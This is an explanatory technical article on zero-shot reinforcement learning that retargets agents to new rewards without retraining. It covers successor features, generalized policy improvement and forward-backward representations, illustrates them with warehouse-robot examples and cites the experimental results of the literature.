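# Retargeting agents to new rewards without retraining, and when it is an advantage

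## What it means to give an agent a new reward without retraining

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually it learns for one reward only. Changing the reward after training doesn't change the agent's behavior, because training has already set the weights of its neural network to suit the old reward, and the finished agent doesn't use the reward to choose its actions. Some agents take their objective as a separate input, so an operator can give them a new one after training. *Retargeting* means giving an agent a new objective in this way, without changing its weights. The *goal input* is the part of the agent's input that specifies the objective, and it may be a reward function, a desired end state, a list of numbers or a sentence.

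A warehouse owner might train a robot to carry boxes quickly from the shelves to the loading dock. If electricity prices then rise, the owner might rather save battery, even if the boxes arrive later.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary for describing this change. The robot's *state* is its position, speed, load and remaining charge at a given moment. An *action* is something it does in that state, such as changing the setting of its wheel motors, and its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state the robot reaches, high for good and low for bad. A *discount* between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much future rewards count now; at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. The *return* is the sum of all the rewards after discounting.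 The *Q-function* of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the Q-function of the best policy is known, the robot only needs to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

Switching the objective from time to battery changes only the reward function. The floor is as slippery as before and the motors draw the same current. In Jeen's example of a smart thermostat, lowering the set temperature from 22 to 18 °C changes the task, while moving the thermostat from a house to an office changes the physics. Retargeting deals with the first kind of change.

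### Three routes to a new reward

The owner can train the robot again. *Task-specific training*, which means training from scratch or updating all the weights for one reward function, requires no computation until someone has chosen the reward, but then requires a full training run for each new one. Jeen's runs, which learned from stored data, took about four hours per task on one data-centre GPU. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used TD3, a standard algorithm that learns one policy for one reward, for comparison on a simulated humanoid. Each of their 45 rewards took 30 million steps of simulated interaction, which at 30 steps a second is more than eleven days of movement.

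Alternatively, the robot can plan again for each new reward, using a learned model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model need not contain a reward, so the owner can train it before deciding what the robot is for. When the reward arrives, a planner searches through imagined sequences of actions for one that scores well. The robot must run this search for every decision, and the computing time varies widely. In the humanoid experiments, an "oracle" planner, which did not have to rely on a learned model, needed at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps, or six seconds of computing for each thirtieth of a second of movement. The planner in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), working on other tasks with a learned model, needed about 20 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for many real robots. A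 learned model can also be used to train a policy. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model once on recordings without rewards and then, for each text or video prompt, trains a policy on trajectories that the model imagines. The resulting policy acts without a search at every step, but each new objective requires another round of training.

The remaining route is to train a whole family of policies before any reward exists, then select one when the reward arrives. A short list of numbers, the *task vector* z, identifies the policy, and computing z from a reward takes only a little arithmetic. Most of the computation therefore happens in advance, and it need not be large. Jeen's basic version took about four GPU-hours for all the tasks in an environment, the same as task-specific training for a single task, though variants designed to cope with poor data took about twelve.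 Once the reward was available, the humanoid of Tirinzoni and colleagues needed about 12 seconds: seven to score stored states under the new reward, three to compute the vector, and two to run the episode. However, the slow planner achieved 17.8 percent more return than the selected policies, and TD3 achieved even more.

### Separating the world from the objective

Selecting a policy for a reward that nobody had in mind during training sounds implausible. It works because of a small piece of algebra.

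Fix a policy. For every state s′, count how often the robot can expect to visit it after taking action a in state s, shrinking later visits by the discount. These counts make up the *successor measure*, M(s, a, s′). Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993 for environments with a finite list of states, and later researchers extended it to continuous ones. The Q-function adds up rewards moment by moment. Grouping the same sum by state gives

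Q(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ₊₁)] = Σₛ′ (Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′)) r(s′) = Σₛ′ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

or Q = M r for short. The floor, the motors and the robot's own habits are all in M. What the owner wants is in r, and only there.

A toy calculation illustrates the separation. Suppose the robot is at a shelf with a box and can either sprint to the dock, which takes one step on the road, or cruise there, which takes two. It then stays at the dock. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The time reward gives 1 for every step at the dock. The battery reward gives the same but subtracts 3 for each step of sprinting and 0.5 for each step of cruising.

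| First action | Visits to "sprinting" | Visits to "cruising" | Visits to "at the dock" | Q, time reward | Q, battery reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Cruise | 0 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.15 |

The three columns of visits are M, and they are the same for both rewards. Multiplying them by the new reward's numbers changes the better action from sprinting to cruising, without new experience or training. But a reward can depend only on what the state records, so if the designers left the battery out of the state, no later reward can depend on it.

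The example is also simpler than real life because the robot makes only one choice. Normally it keeps choosing, and each M describes only one policy. The owner can use the M of the fast-delivery policy to compute how well *that policy* would do on battery. But the best policy for battery may visit different states, and so have a different M. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the separation of M and r as a basis for evaluating a given policy under changing rewards. To find the best policy, an agent needs M for many policies, including one that is good for the new reward. The best Q is then the largest of the products M r.

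This is why selection requires more from training than planning does. A one-step model predicts what happens next, whatever the policy. Jeen thinks of successor methods as far-sighted dynamics models because they predict where a policy will end up many steps later. They have to make these predictions separately for each policy. Even for one policy, the full table quickly becomes impractical, since 10,000 states would require 100 million entries for every action. Practical methods compress the table, for example by tracking a chosen set of state features instead of the states themselves (successor features).

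### What counts as zero-shot

Touati and Ollivier (2021) informally posed the underlying problem in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. Given an environment with no reward, can one compute and store an object that makes it easy to obtain a near-optimal policy for any later reward, without planning?

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) gives the definition now in general use. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, the agent first computes a compact representation of the environment from transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without rewards. Once someone specifies a reward function, the agent must immediately turn that representation into a good policy using only simple calculations, with no planning or further learning. At best, that policy should perform about as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning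 on the same dataset with the task's rewards added. This standard depends on the dataset, so it may be well below the best possible behaviour.

Whoever specifies the reward can write it as an explicit function or supply a fairly small set of states with their rewards. Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for the explicit function and call the other case few-shot with zero planning, because the agent sees some samples of the task. The warehouse owner can apply a formula for battery use to old logs automatically, but a supervisor has to spend time rating individual moments.

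Touati and colleagues note that, practicality aside, the problem can be solved trivially by listing every possible reward up to some precision and training a policy for each. A method that scales has to exploit the relations between tasks. For example, a robot that can get from the shelf to the corridor and from the corridor to the dock already has most of what it needs to get from the shelf to the dock.

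Whether an agent counts as zero-shot depends partly on what computing it does after the reward arrives. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude fine-tuning and planning on the ground that both produce policies that the stored representation did not already contain. For other methods they propose a strict standard, *instant extraction*, which requires that the work of obtaining the policy not grow with the number of behaviours in the representation. An agent that tries a thousand stored policies against the new reward and keeps the best fails that standard, even though it creates no new policy. They treat such cases as borderline. For someone building a system, the label matters less than the amount of computing, and a search that takes a few seconds may be acceptable.

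An older approach trains the agent on a family of goals fixed in advance. The usual example is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the agent is given a state to reach and training covers many such states. A warehouse robot trained this way can go to bay 14 on request, even if it was never sent there in training. It cannot take "go to bay 14, but spend as little charge as possible on the way", because that reward assigns a value to every state along the route instead of specifying a state to reach. Touati and Ollivier say that a goal-trained agent also cannot adapt on the spot to weighted combinations of targets. In zero-shot reinforcement learning as Touati and colleagues define it, by contrast, no family of tasks is specified beforehand.

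The boundary is less clear than that definition suggests. Di Ventura and colleagues allow the set of rewards to be restricted, so they count goal-conditioned learning as a zero-shot method for rewards that consist of reaching a state. The more general methods are also restricted. A task vector of 50 numbers cannot distinguish every reward that a person might write, and Touati and colleagues state that with a vector of finite length, the selected policies are exactly optimal only for a family of rewards with as many dimensions as the vector. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives the current form of this condition, which is that the selected policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the features that the agent learned. Outside that family, the guarantee is only approximate. Researchers are still studying whether one representation can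 serve all rewards in practice, which is the title question of *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026). "Any reward" is best read as meaning that a user can submit any reward but has to check the quality of the resulting policy.

### The question

People who propose separate goal inputs often do so to make oversight easier. A person could read the agent's objective and edit it, which nobody can do with an objective spread through millions of weights. They usually regard any drop in performance as a tradeoff for that oversight. The claim to test is that the separation also has a practical advantage, because one trained agent can serve many objectives that would otherwise each need their own training.

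Three quantities decide it: the performance lost on each task, the cost of each new task, and the number of tasks. Let P be the one-off cost of training the family of policies, c the cost of retargeting it once, T the cost of task-specific training for one reward, and L the value lost on a task because the retargeted agent does it less well, all in the same currency. Over n tasks, reuse is cheaper when

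If T exceeds c + L, the condition P + n(c + L) < nT is equivalent to n > P / (T − c − L).

Counting only GPU time, with c close to zero and L ignored, Jeen's figures put the break-even point at one task for the basic method (4 hours against 4) and three for the more careful variants (12 against 4). But ignoring L strongly favors the zero-shot methods. In the tests of Touati and colleagues, the best zero-shot method averaged 81 percent of the score of TD3 trained on the same data. The first humanoid model of Tirinzoni and colleagues reached 61 percent of the score of TD3 retrained for each reward with fresh interaction. If L is larger than the saving T − c, the zero-shot method never breaks even, however many tasks there are. L also grows with use, because a robot that wastes a little charge on each trip does so for as long as it runs, while training happens only once. A warehouse that changes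 its priorities every shift could therefore rightly make a different choice from one that changes them every five years, even with the same robot and the same scores.

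## Reusing stored behaviours through successor features

Successor features compress the successor measure enough to store it for several policies. Generalized policy improvement then combines those policies into one that suits a new reward.

### From states to features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed the successor representation as a way to represent states when estimating returns. It treats two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them. Two shelves on opposite sides of a wall may be half a metre apart, but a robot goes on from them to different places, so a return estimate learned at one is a poor guide to the other. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of predicting what follows but replaced the list of states with *features*, which are numbers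 describing each step.

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot choose two features, parcels delivered and battery used. Every step then has a short list of feature values, φ. The owner supplies a list of *weights*, w, with one weight per feature, and the reward for the step is

r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂.

The weights set how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. With w = (1, −0.5), each parcel adds 1 and each unit of battery used subtracts 0.5. Barreto and colleagues give the similar example of a production line that stays the same while the prices of its goods vary, so that each new price list is a new w.

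The *successor features* of a policy, ψ(s, a), are the discounted totals of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The Q-function follows in one line:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ (φₜ·w)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ φₜ]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The weights can move outside the sum because they are the same at every step. For 10,000 states and two features, ψ takes 20,000 numbers per action, compared with 100 million for the full table. If the designers instead use one feature per state, to mark which state the robot has reached, ψ becomes the successor measure again and w becomes the list of rewards.

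Learning ψ requires no new machinery. It obeys the same kind of recursion as a Q-function,

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′))],

where π(s′) is the action that the policy takes in the next state. Each feature plays the part of a reward, so any standard reinforcement learning method can learn its total.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the formula r = φ·w can represent any reward in principle, because designers could include the reward itself as a feature. It is restrictive in practice because designers choose the features before they know the reward.

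### Generalized policy improvement

Suppose the owner has trained two policies for earlier tasks and stored their successor features. When a new w arrives, the robot does the following in each state:

1. For every stored policy and every available action, it computes the score ψ(s, a)·w.
2. It finds the highest score in the whole list.
3. It takes the action with that score, and repeats the calculation in the next state.

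This procedure is called *generalized policy improvement*. In the example below, the robot is at a junction and can go left or right. The first row gives the expected totals if it goes left and then follows policy 1.

| Stored policy and first action | Parcels delivered | Battery used | Score for w = (1, −0.5) | Score for w = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, left | 10 | 6 | 7 | −2 |
| Policy 1, right | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
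| Policy 2, left | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Policy 2, right | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

When the battery penalty is 0.5, the best score is 7 and the robot goes left. When the penalty is 2, the best score is 3 and the robot goes right. The decision changes at a penalty of 0.75, where the first and last rows both score 5.5. A different policy may have the best score at the next junction, so the robot's route can differ from that of either stored policy.

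Now suppose the owner also wants the robot to be quiet, because the left-hand route passes an office. Going left with policy 1 makes 8 units of noise, going right with policy 2 makes 1, and each unit reduces the reward by 1. With battery at 0.5, the true value of going left is 7 − 8 = −1, and that of going right is 6 − 1 = 5. But neither φ nor ψ has an entry for noise, so w has no weight for it, and the robot still computes 7 and 6 and goes left.

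Adjusting the two existing weights does not solve this. Two routes with the same parcels and battery use get the same score under every w, however loud one of them is. If the robot estimates w from examples of the reward, the fit may attribute part of the noise penalty to battery use, since the two rise together here. The robot would then save battery needlessly on quiet routes. The owner can add a noise feature later, but this requires learning a third entry of ψ for every stored policy, and none of those policies was trained to be quiet.

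### What the method guarantees

Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact successor features, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state and for every w. Suppose the best score in the current state is 7, for an action evaluated under policy 1. The robot could get an expected return of 7 by taking that action and following policy 1 to the end. In the next state, it departs from policy 1 only for an action that scores at least as high as policy 1's own, so choosing again cannot lower the expected return. If no single policy has the best score everywhere, the combined policy is strictly better than all of them.

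This guarantee is relative to the library. If every stored policy is bad at the new task, the combination may be bad too. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy, on the assumption that each stored policy is optimal for its own weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε).

Here d is the distance between the new w and the nearest w for which the library has a policy, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector φ on any step, and ε is the largest error in the estimated scores. The agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved.

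The multiplier makes the bound loose. With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1.2, which fit the parcel table, the bound allows a loss of 2.4 even if the nearest stored policy's battery price is only 0.1 away. At a distance of 0.5, it allows a loss of 12, which is more than the best score in the table. The bound also multiplies estimation errors by 20, or by 200 at γ = 0.99. These errors matter particularly here because the robot picks the highest score, and an overestimated score is more likely to be the highest.

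### The transfer experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method on navigation through four connected rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. The 12 objects belonged to three classes. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began in which each class had a new random reward between −1 and 1, for 250 tasks in total. The agent stored new successor features for each task. Its average return was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that also keeps its old policies. Policy reuse roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning, which started afresh on each task.

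Most of the lasting gain came from combining policies through generalized policy improvement. When the researchers switched this off but kept the successor features, the agent started ahead of policy reuse but finished at about the same level. Features that the agent learned from the first 20 tasks worked well, and adding irrelevant features or random noise reduced returns only gradually.

These results are stronger evidence of faster learning than of retargeting, because the agent kept learning during each task. It doubled its competitors' return, but they had only 20,000 steps to learn in, so the comparison does not show how close it came to a fully trained specialist.

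A second experiment is closer to the owner's problem. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 target positions but trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. The researchers scaled the returns so that 1 was the average result of DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, trained separately on each target. The agent quickly became near-optimal on the training targets. Its returns on the other eight also rose, although it had learned no policies for them. However, the designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the features already covered the test rewards.

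*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) moved the object-collecting task to a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only through first-person images. The room held four types of object, and each task set a reward for each type. The agent trained on a few base tasks, all with positive rewards, and was then tested on nine tasks with positive, negative or mixed rewards.

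The researchers also found that they could simply use the rewards of the base tasks as features. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary Q-value, the value of one base policy under one base reward. This avoids learning ψ from features that are still changing, which had made training unstable.

On the test tasks, one version of the agent only fitted w, without learning a new policy, and performed well almost at once. Agents that learned the test tasks by reinforcement learning took far longer, though on some tasks they eventually matched or passed it. Another version used the stored policies and also trained a specialist for the new task, and it did best on almost every task. The specialist added almost nothing on tasks with only positive rewards. On tasks with negative rewards, it gradually took over from the stored policies, because policies for collecting objects are of little use for avoiding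 them.

### Rewards outside the span

The *span* of the features is the set of rewards that some w can express. A wish about noise lies outside the span of parcels and battery. The 2018 paper extends the guarantee to such rewards by adding one term:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (distance from the true reward to an expressible one + distance from that reward to the nearest stored task + ε).

Each distance is the largest difference between the two rewards on any single step. The formula therefore covers the noise example, but it isn't helpful there. If noise can lower the reward by up to 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the first term alone allows a loss of 20.

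Actual losses can be much smaller. Barreto and colleagues retrained the agent on base tasks in which the third and fourth types of object always carried the same reward, so that no w could assign them different rewards. They then tested it on tasks where the two rewards differed. Performance suffered in some cases, but generally not by much. The omission was fairly mild, since the agent could still assign the correct rewards to the other two types, so the result is weak evidence about a reward that depends mainly on something the features leave out.

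### Which policies to store

A library can also fail when the features are perfect. Suppose all the base tasks in the three-dimensional room had used negative rewards. Their span would be the same, so each test reward would still have a w that expresses it. But standing still would be optimal in every base task, and policies that stand still cannot be combined into one that collects objects.

The distance bound suggests a simple rule for building the library. The agent stores a new policy only if its w is farther than some threshold from every stored w, and replaces the policy with the nearest w when memory is full. This keeps the library spread out but does not determine which tasks to train on.

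Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, show that one policy per feature is enough under strict conditions. The environment must be deterministic, the return undiscounted, and the agent able to collect each feature without triggering the others. Each policy must also be trained with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. Earlier studies usually set the other weights to zero, which produces policies that are indifferent to the other features. In a grid world with red and green items, the pair of policies trained with zero weights failed on tasks where one colour was good and the other bad, while the pair trained with negative weights did well on all 17 test tasks. The warehouse doesn't meet the conditions, because the robot cannot deliver a parcel without using battery.

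Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy*, drop those conditions and look for a *convex coverage set*, a library that contains an optimal policy for every weight vector w. Generalized policy improvement with such a library is optimal for every reward in the span of the features.

Their algorithm trains next on the task where the current library could be furthest from optimal. Suppose policy 1 would go left at the junction and policy 2 would go right. With a penalty of b per unit of battery used, they are worth 10 − 6b and 7 − 2b. These lines cross at b = 0.75. The best achievable value is a convex curve on or above both lines, so its gap above the higher line must be largest either at the crossing or at one end of the penalty range. The algorithm trains at the ends first, then at the crossings, and stops when no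 crossing leaves room for improvement.

In Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine trades off treasure against time, generalized policy improvement over just three trained policies recovered the whole coverage set. The algorithm solved a version of the arm task after five rounds of training, while the competing methods had not reached that level after fifteen.

As the number of features rises, coverage sets become harder to compute and often grow exponentially. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of stored policies by adding a second learned policy that resets the weights in each state. The robot might give battery use a high weight in the corridor and a low one near the dock, even though the owner's w stays fixed. The researchers prove that a library no larger than the coverage set, and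 possibly smaller, can then produce an optimal policy for every reward in the span and for some outside it. However, someone has to train the second policy in advance. The alternative is to replace the list of policies with one network and a task vector.

### Learning more accurate successor features

All these guarantees weaken as the error ε grows, and a standard way of training ψ can leave it large. The network's prediction for one state should match the features of the current step plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Standard training adjusts the first prediction and treats the second as fixed, which can make learning oscillate or diverge. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, adjust both. Averaged over three training runs, the final return rose from 0.41 to 3.38 in a four-room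 grid world and from 38.68 to 71.71 on the arm task. It also rose by 24 to 39 percent in three mazes, and training steps took no longer.

These gains are large, but each agent was tested on the same tasks it had trained on. The results show better retention of old skills, but they don't show how much an agent would gain on a new reward. The convergence proof applies to variants that draw training tasks at random, while the variant with the highest returns learned them in sequence.

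For environments with a finite set of feature values, Shrirao and colleagues use a form of successor features that predicts how often each combination of values will occur. The reward can then be any function of the features. If charge is one of the features, an owner could ask the robot to ignore battery use until the charge falls below 20 percent, but the reward still could not depend on noise, which is not a feature.

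A network that also learns the features can reduce its prediction error to zero by making every feature constant, but then no choice of w can distinguish the rewards of different states. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) prevents this by training the network on its errors in predicting the return, which constant features cannot remove. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the features that work best for rewards outside their span. It covers three families of rewards and assumes that the new policies stay close to a reference policy.

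## Training one network for every reward with forward-backward representations

Building a library takes a training run for every policy in it. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaced the library with one network that takes the task vector z as input and represents a policy for every value of z. Designers still had to supply the features. Touati and Ollivier removed that requirement by learning the features together with the policies.

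### A policy for every vector

Suppose again that the features φ are parcels delivered and battery used. For each vector z, let π_z be the best policy for the reward φ·z. The vector (1, −0.5) then identifies the policy for the owner's original weights, and (1, −0.6) identifies the policy for a slightly thriftier owner. *Universal successor features*, ψ(s, a, z), are the successor features of π_z. One network learns them for all z, and the robot acts by the rule

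π_z(s) = the action a with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z.

For a reward with weights w, the owner can set z = w, which *Robust Successor Features* (2026) presents as the standard way to use such a network. But z selects a policy while w describes a reward, so they don't have to be equal. The owner can also choose several vectors z and apply generalized policy improvement to their policies.

Borsa and colleagues extend the earlier bound on the loss to such lists. Putting w itself on the list makes the distance to the nearest vector zero. The result then depends on how well the network interpolates to a vector it may never have trained on.

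Interpolation is hardest where the best policy changes. At the junction in the earlier example, the robot's expected totals jump from 10 parcels and 6 units of battery to 7 parcels and 2 units when the battery penalty passes 0.75. Near that penalty, a smooth network will predict totals somewhere between these values.

### Splitting the visits into two maps

A reward for quietness remains out of reach, because neither feature records noise. Touati and Ollivier therefore modelled the successor measure itself instead of the totals of chosen features. Their *forward-backward representation*, or FB, consists of two learned maps. The forward map F takes a state, an action and a task vector, and returns d numbers. The backward map B takes a state and also returns d numbers. Training fits their product to the visits of each policy π_z:

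M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that falls in state s′. Dividing by it matters in continuous environments, where the chance of hitting any exact state is zero. F·B therefore measures how often the policy visits s′ relative to how often s′ appears in the data. The algorithm doesn't need to compute ρ, because it only samples states from the data.

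F describes where the robot will go from here under π_z, and B describes how to reach s′. For 10,000 states and d = 50, a table of F would have 500,000 entries per action for each policy, compared with 100 million for M, and a table of B would have 500,000 in total. In practice, F and B are neural networks. As before, but with F in place of ψ, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

The way to compute z from a reward follows from Q = M r. Substituting the product for M gives

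Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = Σₛ′ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′).

To compute z_r, the owner takes some stored states, multiplies B(s) by the reward in each, and averages the results. If the reward is for reaching a single state s, z_r is a multiple of B(s). The multiple doesn't affect the choice of action, so the owner can use B(s) directly.

For any z, F(s, a, z)·z_r is the Q-function of the policy π_z under the new reward. If z = z_r, it is also the score that the policy maximizes to pick an action. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own Q-function, which makes it optimal for the new reward by a basic result of dynamic programming.

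That argument proves the central theorem of FB. For any bounded reward, π_z with z = z_r is an optimal policy, provided that:

- F·B ρ equals the successor measure of π_z exactly, for every z, state and action;
- π_z really takes the action with the highest F·z, for every z;
- the average that defines z_r uses the same data distribution ρ as training.

No training run meets these conditions exactly, so Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from imperfect training. If the average error in F·B is at most ε, the policy loses at most 3ε r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the size of the largest reward. This bound is useful only when the error is very small. At γ = 0.99, F·B averages 100 over the data, so an error of 1 percent of that average means ε = 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound then allows a loss of 300, although no policy can earn more than 100. A builder therefore has to measure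 how well the method works in practice.

### The training loop

F and B train on stored transitions without rewards. In the version that Touati and colleagues tested, training repeats these steps a million times:

1. Draw 1,024 transitions from the data, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s₊.
2. Draw a task vector z for each transition. Half are random directions, which correspond to random rewards. The other half are B(g) for a random stored state g, which corresponds to the goal of reaching g.
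3. Ask the current policy which action a₊ it would take in s₊ under z.
4. Draw other states s′ from the data, independently of the transition.
5. Update F and B to reduce the temporal-difference loss below.
6. Update the policy network towards actions with a higher F(s, a, z)·z.
7. Move the slowly changing copies of the networks, F̄ and B̄, a little towards the current ones.

The loss is

L = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(s₊, a₊, z)·B̄(s′))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)·B(s₊)].

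The loss comes from a recursion in which the robot's expected visits to s′ equal the chance of arriving there on the next step, plus γ times its expected visits from the next state onwards. The squared part makes the prediction from s agree with the discounted prediction from s₊, the state the robot reached next. The subtracted part raises the predicted visits to s₊. Every transition reaches some state, so the network can learn from all of them, whereas a robot that learns from a reward for one distant goal may get no reward for a long time.

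The subtracted part also prevents the collapse that can affect learned successor features, because F = B = 0 does not minimize the loss. An extra penalty keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and of similar size, since otherwise F could grow and B could shrink without changing their product.

The full loss trains F(s, a, z) to evaluate each policy under every reward, but the robot only uses the product F(s, a, z)·z. Touati and colleagues therefore added a smaller loss on that product alone, which made a modest difference. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) also uses this added loss.

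No one knows whether the loop settles on the right answer. F has to predict where the policy goes, and each change to F also changes the policy. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* shows that, because of this circularity, the standard proof of convergence for value learning does not apply. The paper also tests FB in an environment with only three states and three actions, where the right answers can be calculated. After 100,000 training steps, the predicted visit ratios still had an error of about 0.04.

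Their alternative, one-step FB, removes z from the input of F. The forward map predicts only the visits of the policy that collected the data, and the new policy picks actions with a high F(s, a)·z. In effect, the robot chooses its next action as if it would then behave as it did in the data. Errors in the three-state environment fell to one ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps, and the method beat ordinary FB on average across ten benchmark domains. However, one-step FB converges to an easier target. It improves on the recorded behaviour only once, so its policy may be suboptimal for a task that needs several rounds of improvement. The benchmark result suggests that training stably towards an easier target can work better than failing to reach a more ambitious one.

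### What a short vector leaves out

Policies from a vector of d numbers are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. The theorem can still cover every bounded reward because it assumes an exact factorization, which needs a very large d. No column of the successor measure is a weighted sum of the others, so a product of two maps with d outputs can reproduce the measure exactly only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 states and five actions, d must be at least 50,000. In a continuous environment, no finite d is enough, however large the networks.

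With a practical d of 50 or 100, z_r contains only that many averages of the reward. Rewards with the same averages produce the same policy, and a reward that is uncorrelated with every output of B gives z_r = 0, as if there were no reward. Touati and colleagues show that if the factorization holds, F gives the successor features of a rescaled B. FB therefore has the same limitation as universal successor features, with B's outputs as the features. Its advantage is that the features are learned in training, so a designer can raise d without inventing more of them. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that some rewards outside the span of B produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values.

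A small example from Touati and colleagues shows how much a good choice of features can achieve. Suppose a robot moves left or right around a ring of n positions. The obvious way to let it reach any position is to use one feature per position, n in all. Two features are enough:

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n)).

On a ring of 12 positions, numbered like a clock, a reward of 1 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere is not in the span of the two features. The closest reward in the span is proportional to cos(2π(s − 3)/12), which equals 1 at position 3, about 0.87 at positions 2 and 4, 0.5 at 1 and 5, and −1 at position 9 on the far side. It falls off equally in both directions, so a robot that maximizes it takes the shortest way to position 3. The policy is therefore correct even though the fitted reward is wrong at almost every position. The same two features work for all n goals on a ring of n positions,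 and on a d-dimensional grid, 2d features are enough for every goal.

They fail for other rewards. If positions 3 and 9 both carry a reward of 1, their sines and cosines cancel, so the task vector is zero and the robot has no reason to move in either direction. Adding a sine and a cosine that go around twice, cos(4πs/n) and sin(4πs/n), solves this case because these features have the same values at opposite positions and don't cancel. More dimensions can therefore represent finer patterns of reward.

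Features that describe the state perfectly can still be bad for control. In a flat maze, the coordinates x and y give the robot's exact position, but every reward in their span has the form ax + by, which is highest at an edge of the maze. The owner can use these features to send the robot as far north as possible, but not to stop it at a shelf in the middle. Several general-purpose representation methods failed on the maze for this reason. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and reconstruct states, which it can do perfectly with x and y alone.

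A designer who knows which parts of the state future rewards will depend on can make FB's task easier. Touati and Ollivier give F the full state but B only the relevant part. In their experiments on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, F received the screen image and B only the agent's position. With a large enough d, this covers every reward that depends only on position, including rewards that are not weighted sums of the coordinates. The warehouse owner could likewise give B only the robot's position and charge, but could not then reward quietness later.

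### Why long-run visits compress well

FB discards most of the successor measure, so it depends on the discarded part being small. That part is usually small for long-run visits but not for single steps. In any physical system with short time steps, the next state is close to the current one, so the single-step transition matrix is close to the identity matrix, which has no dominant patterns to keep.

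In the ring example, a robot steps left or right at random around 100 positions, and the reward pattern rises and falls k times around the ring. Averaging this pattern over the robot's next position multiplies it by λ = cos(2πk/100). Summing over all future steps with a discount of 0.99 multiplies it by λ/(1 − 0.99λ).

| Waves around the ring | Multiplier after one step | Multiplier over all future steps |
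|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

A model with few dimensions has to drop most of these patterns. In a single-step model, the ten-wave pattern is almost as strong as the one-wave pattern, so dropping it causes a large error. Over the long run, it is only 5 percent as strong as the one-wave pattern, because the robot passes through its peaks and troughs, which average out. Touati and colleagues suggest that this is why factorizing long-run visits gave better features in their tests than factorizing single steps.

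The same averaging determines which details FB loses. Touati and Ollivier found that their agents kept the long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally. A warehouse robot with a short task vector might find the right aisle easily but be imprecise about the shelf. Compression also works less well for purposeful movement than for random wandering. If the robot always moves right, the strength of a pattern falls roughly as 1/k, compared with 1/k² for the random walk, so more patterns remain important.

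### Other ways to learn the features

FB learns features and policies with one loss. An alternative is to learn the features separately and then train universal successor features on them. Feature-learning methods differ in which aspects of a state they emphasize.

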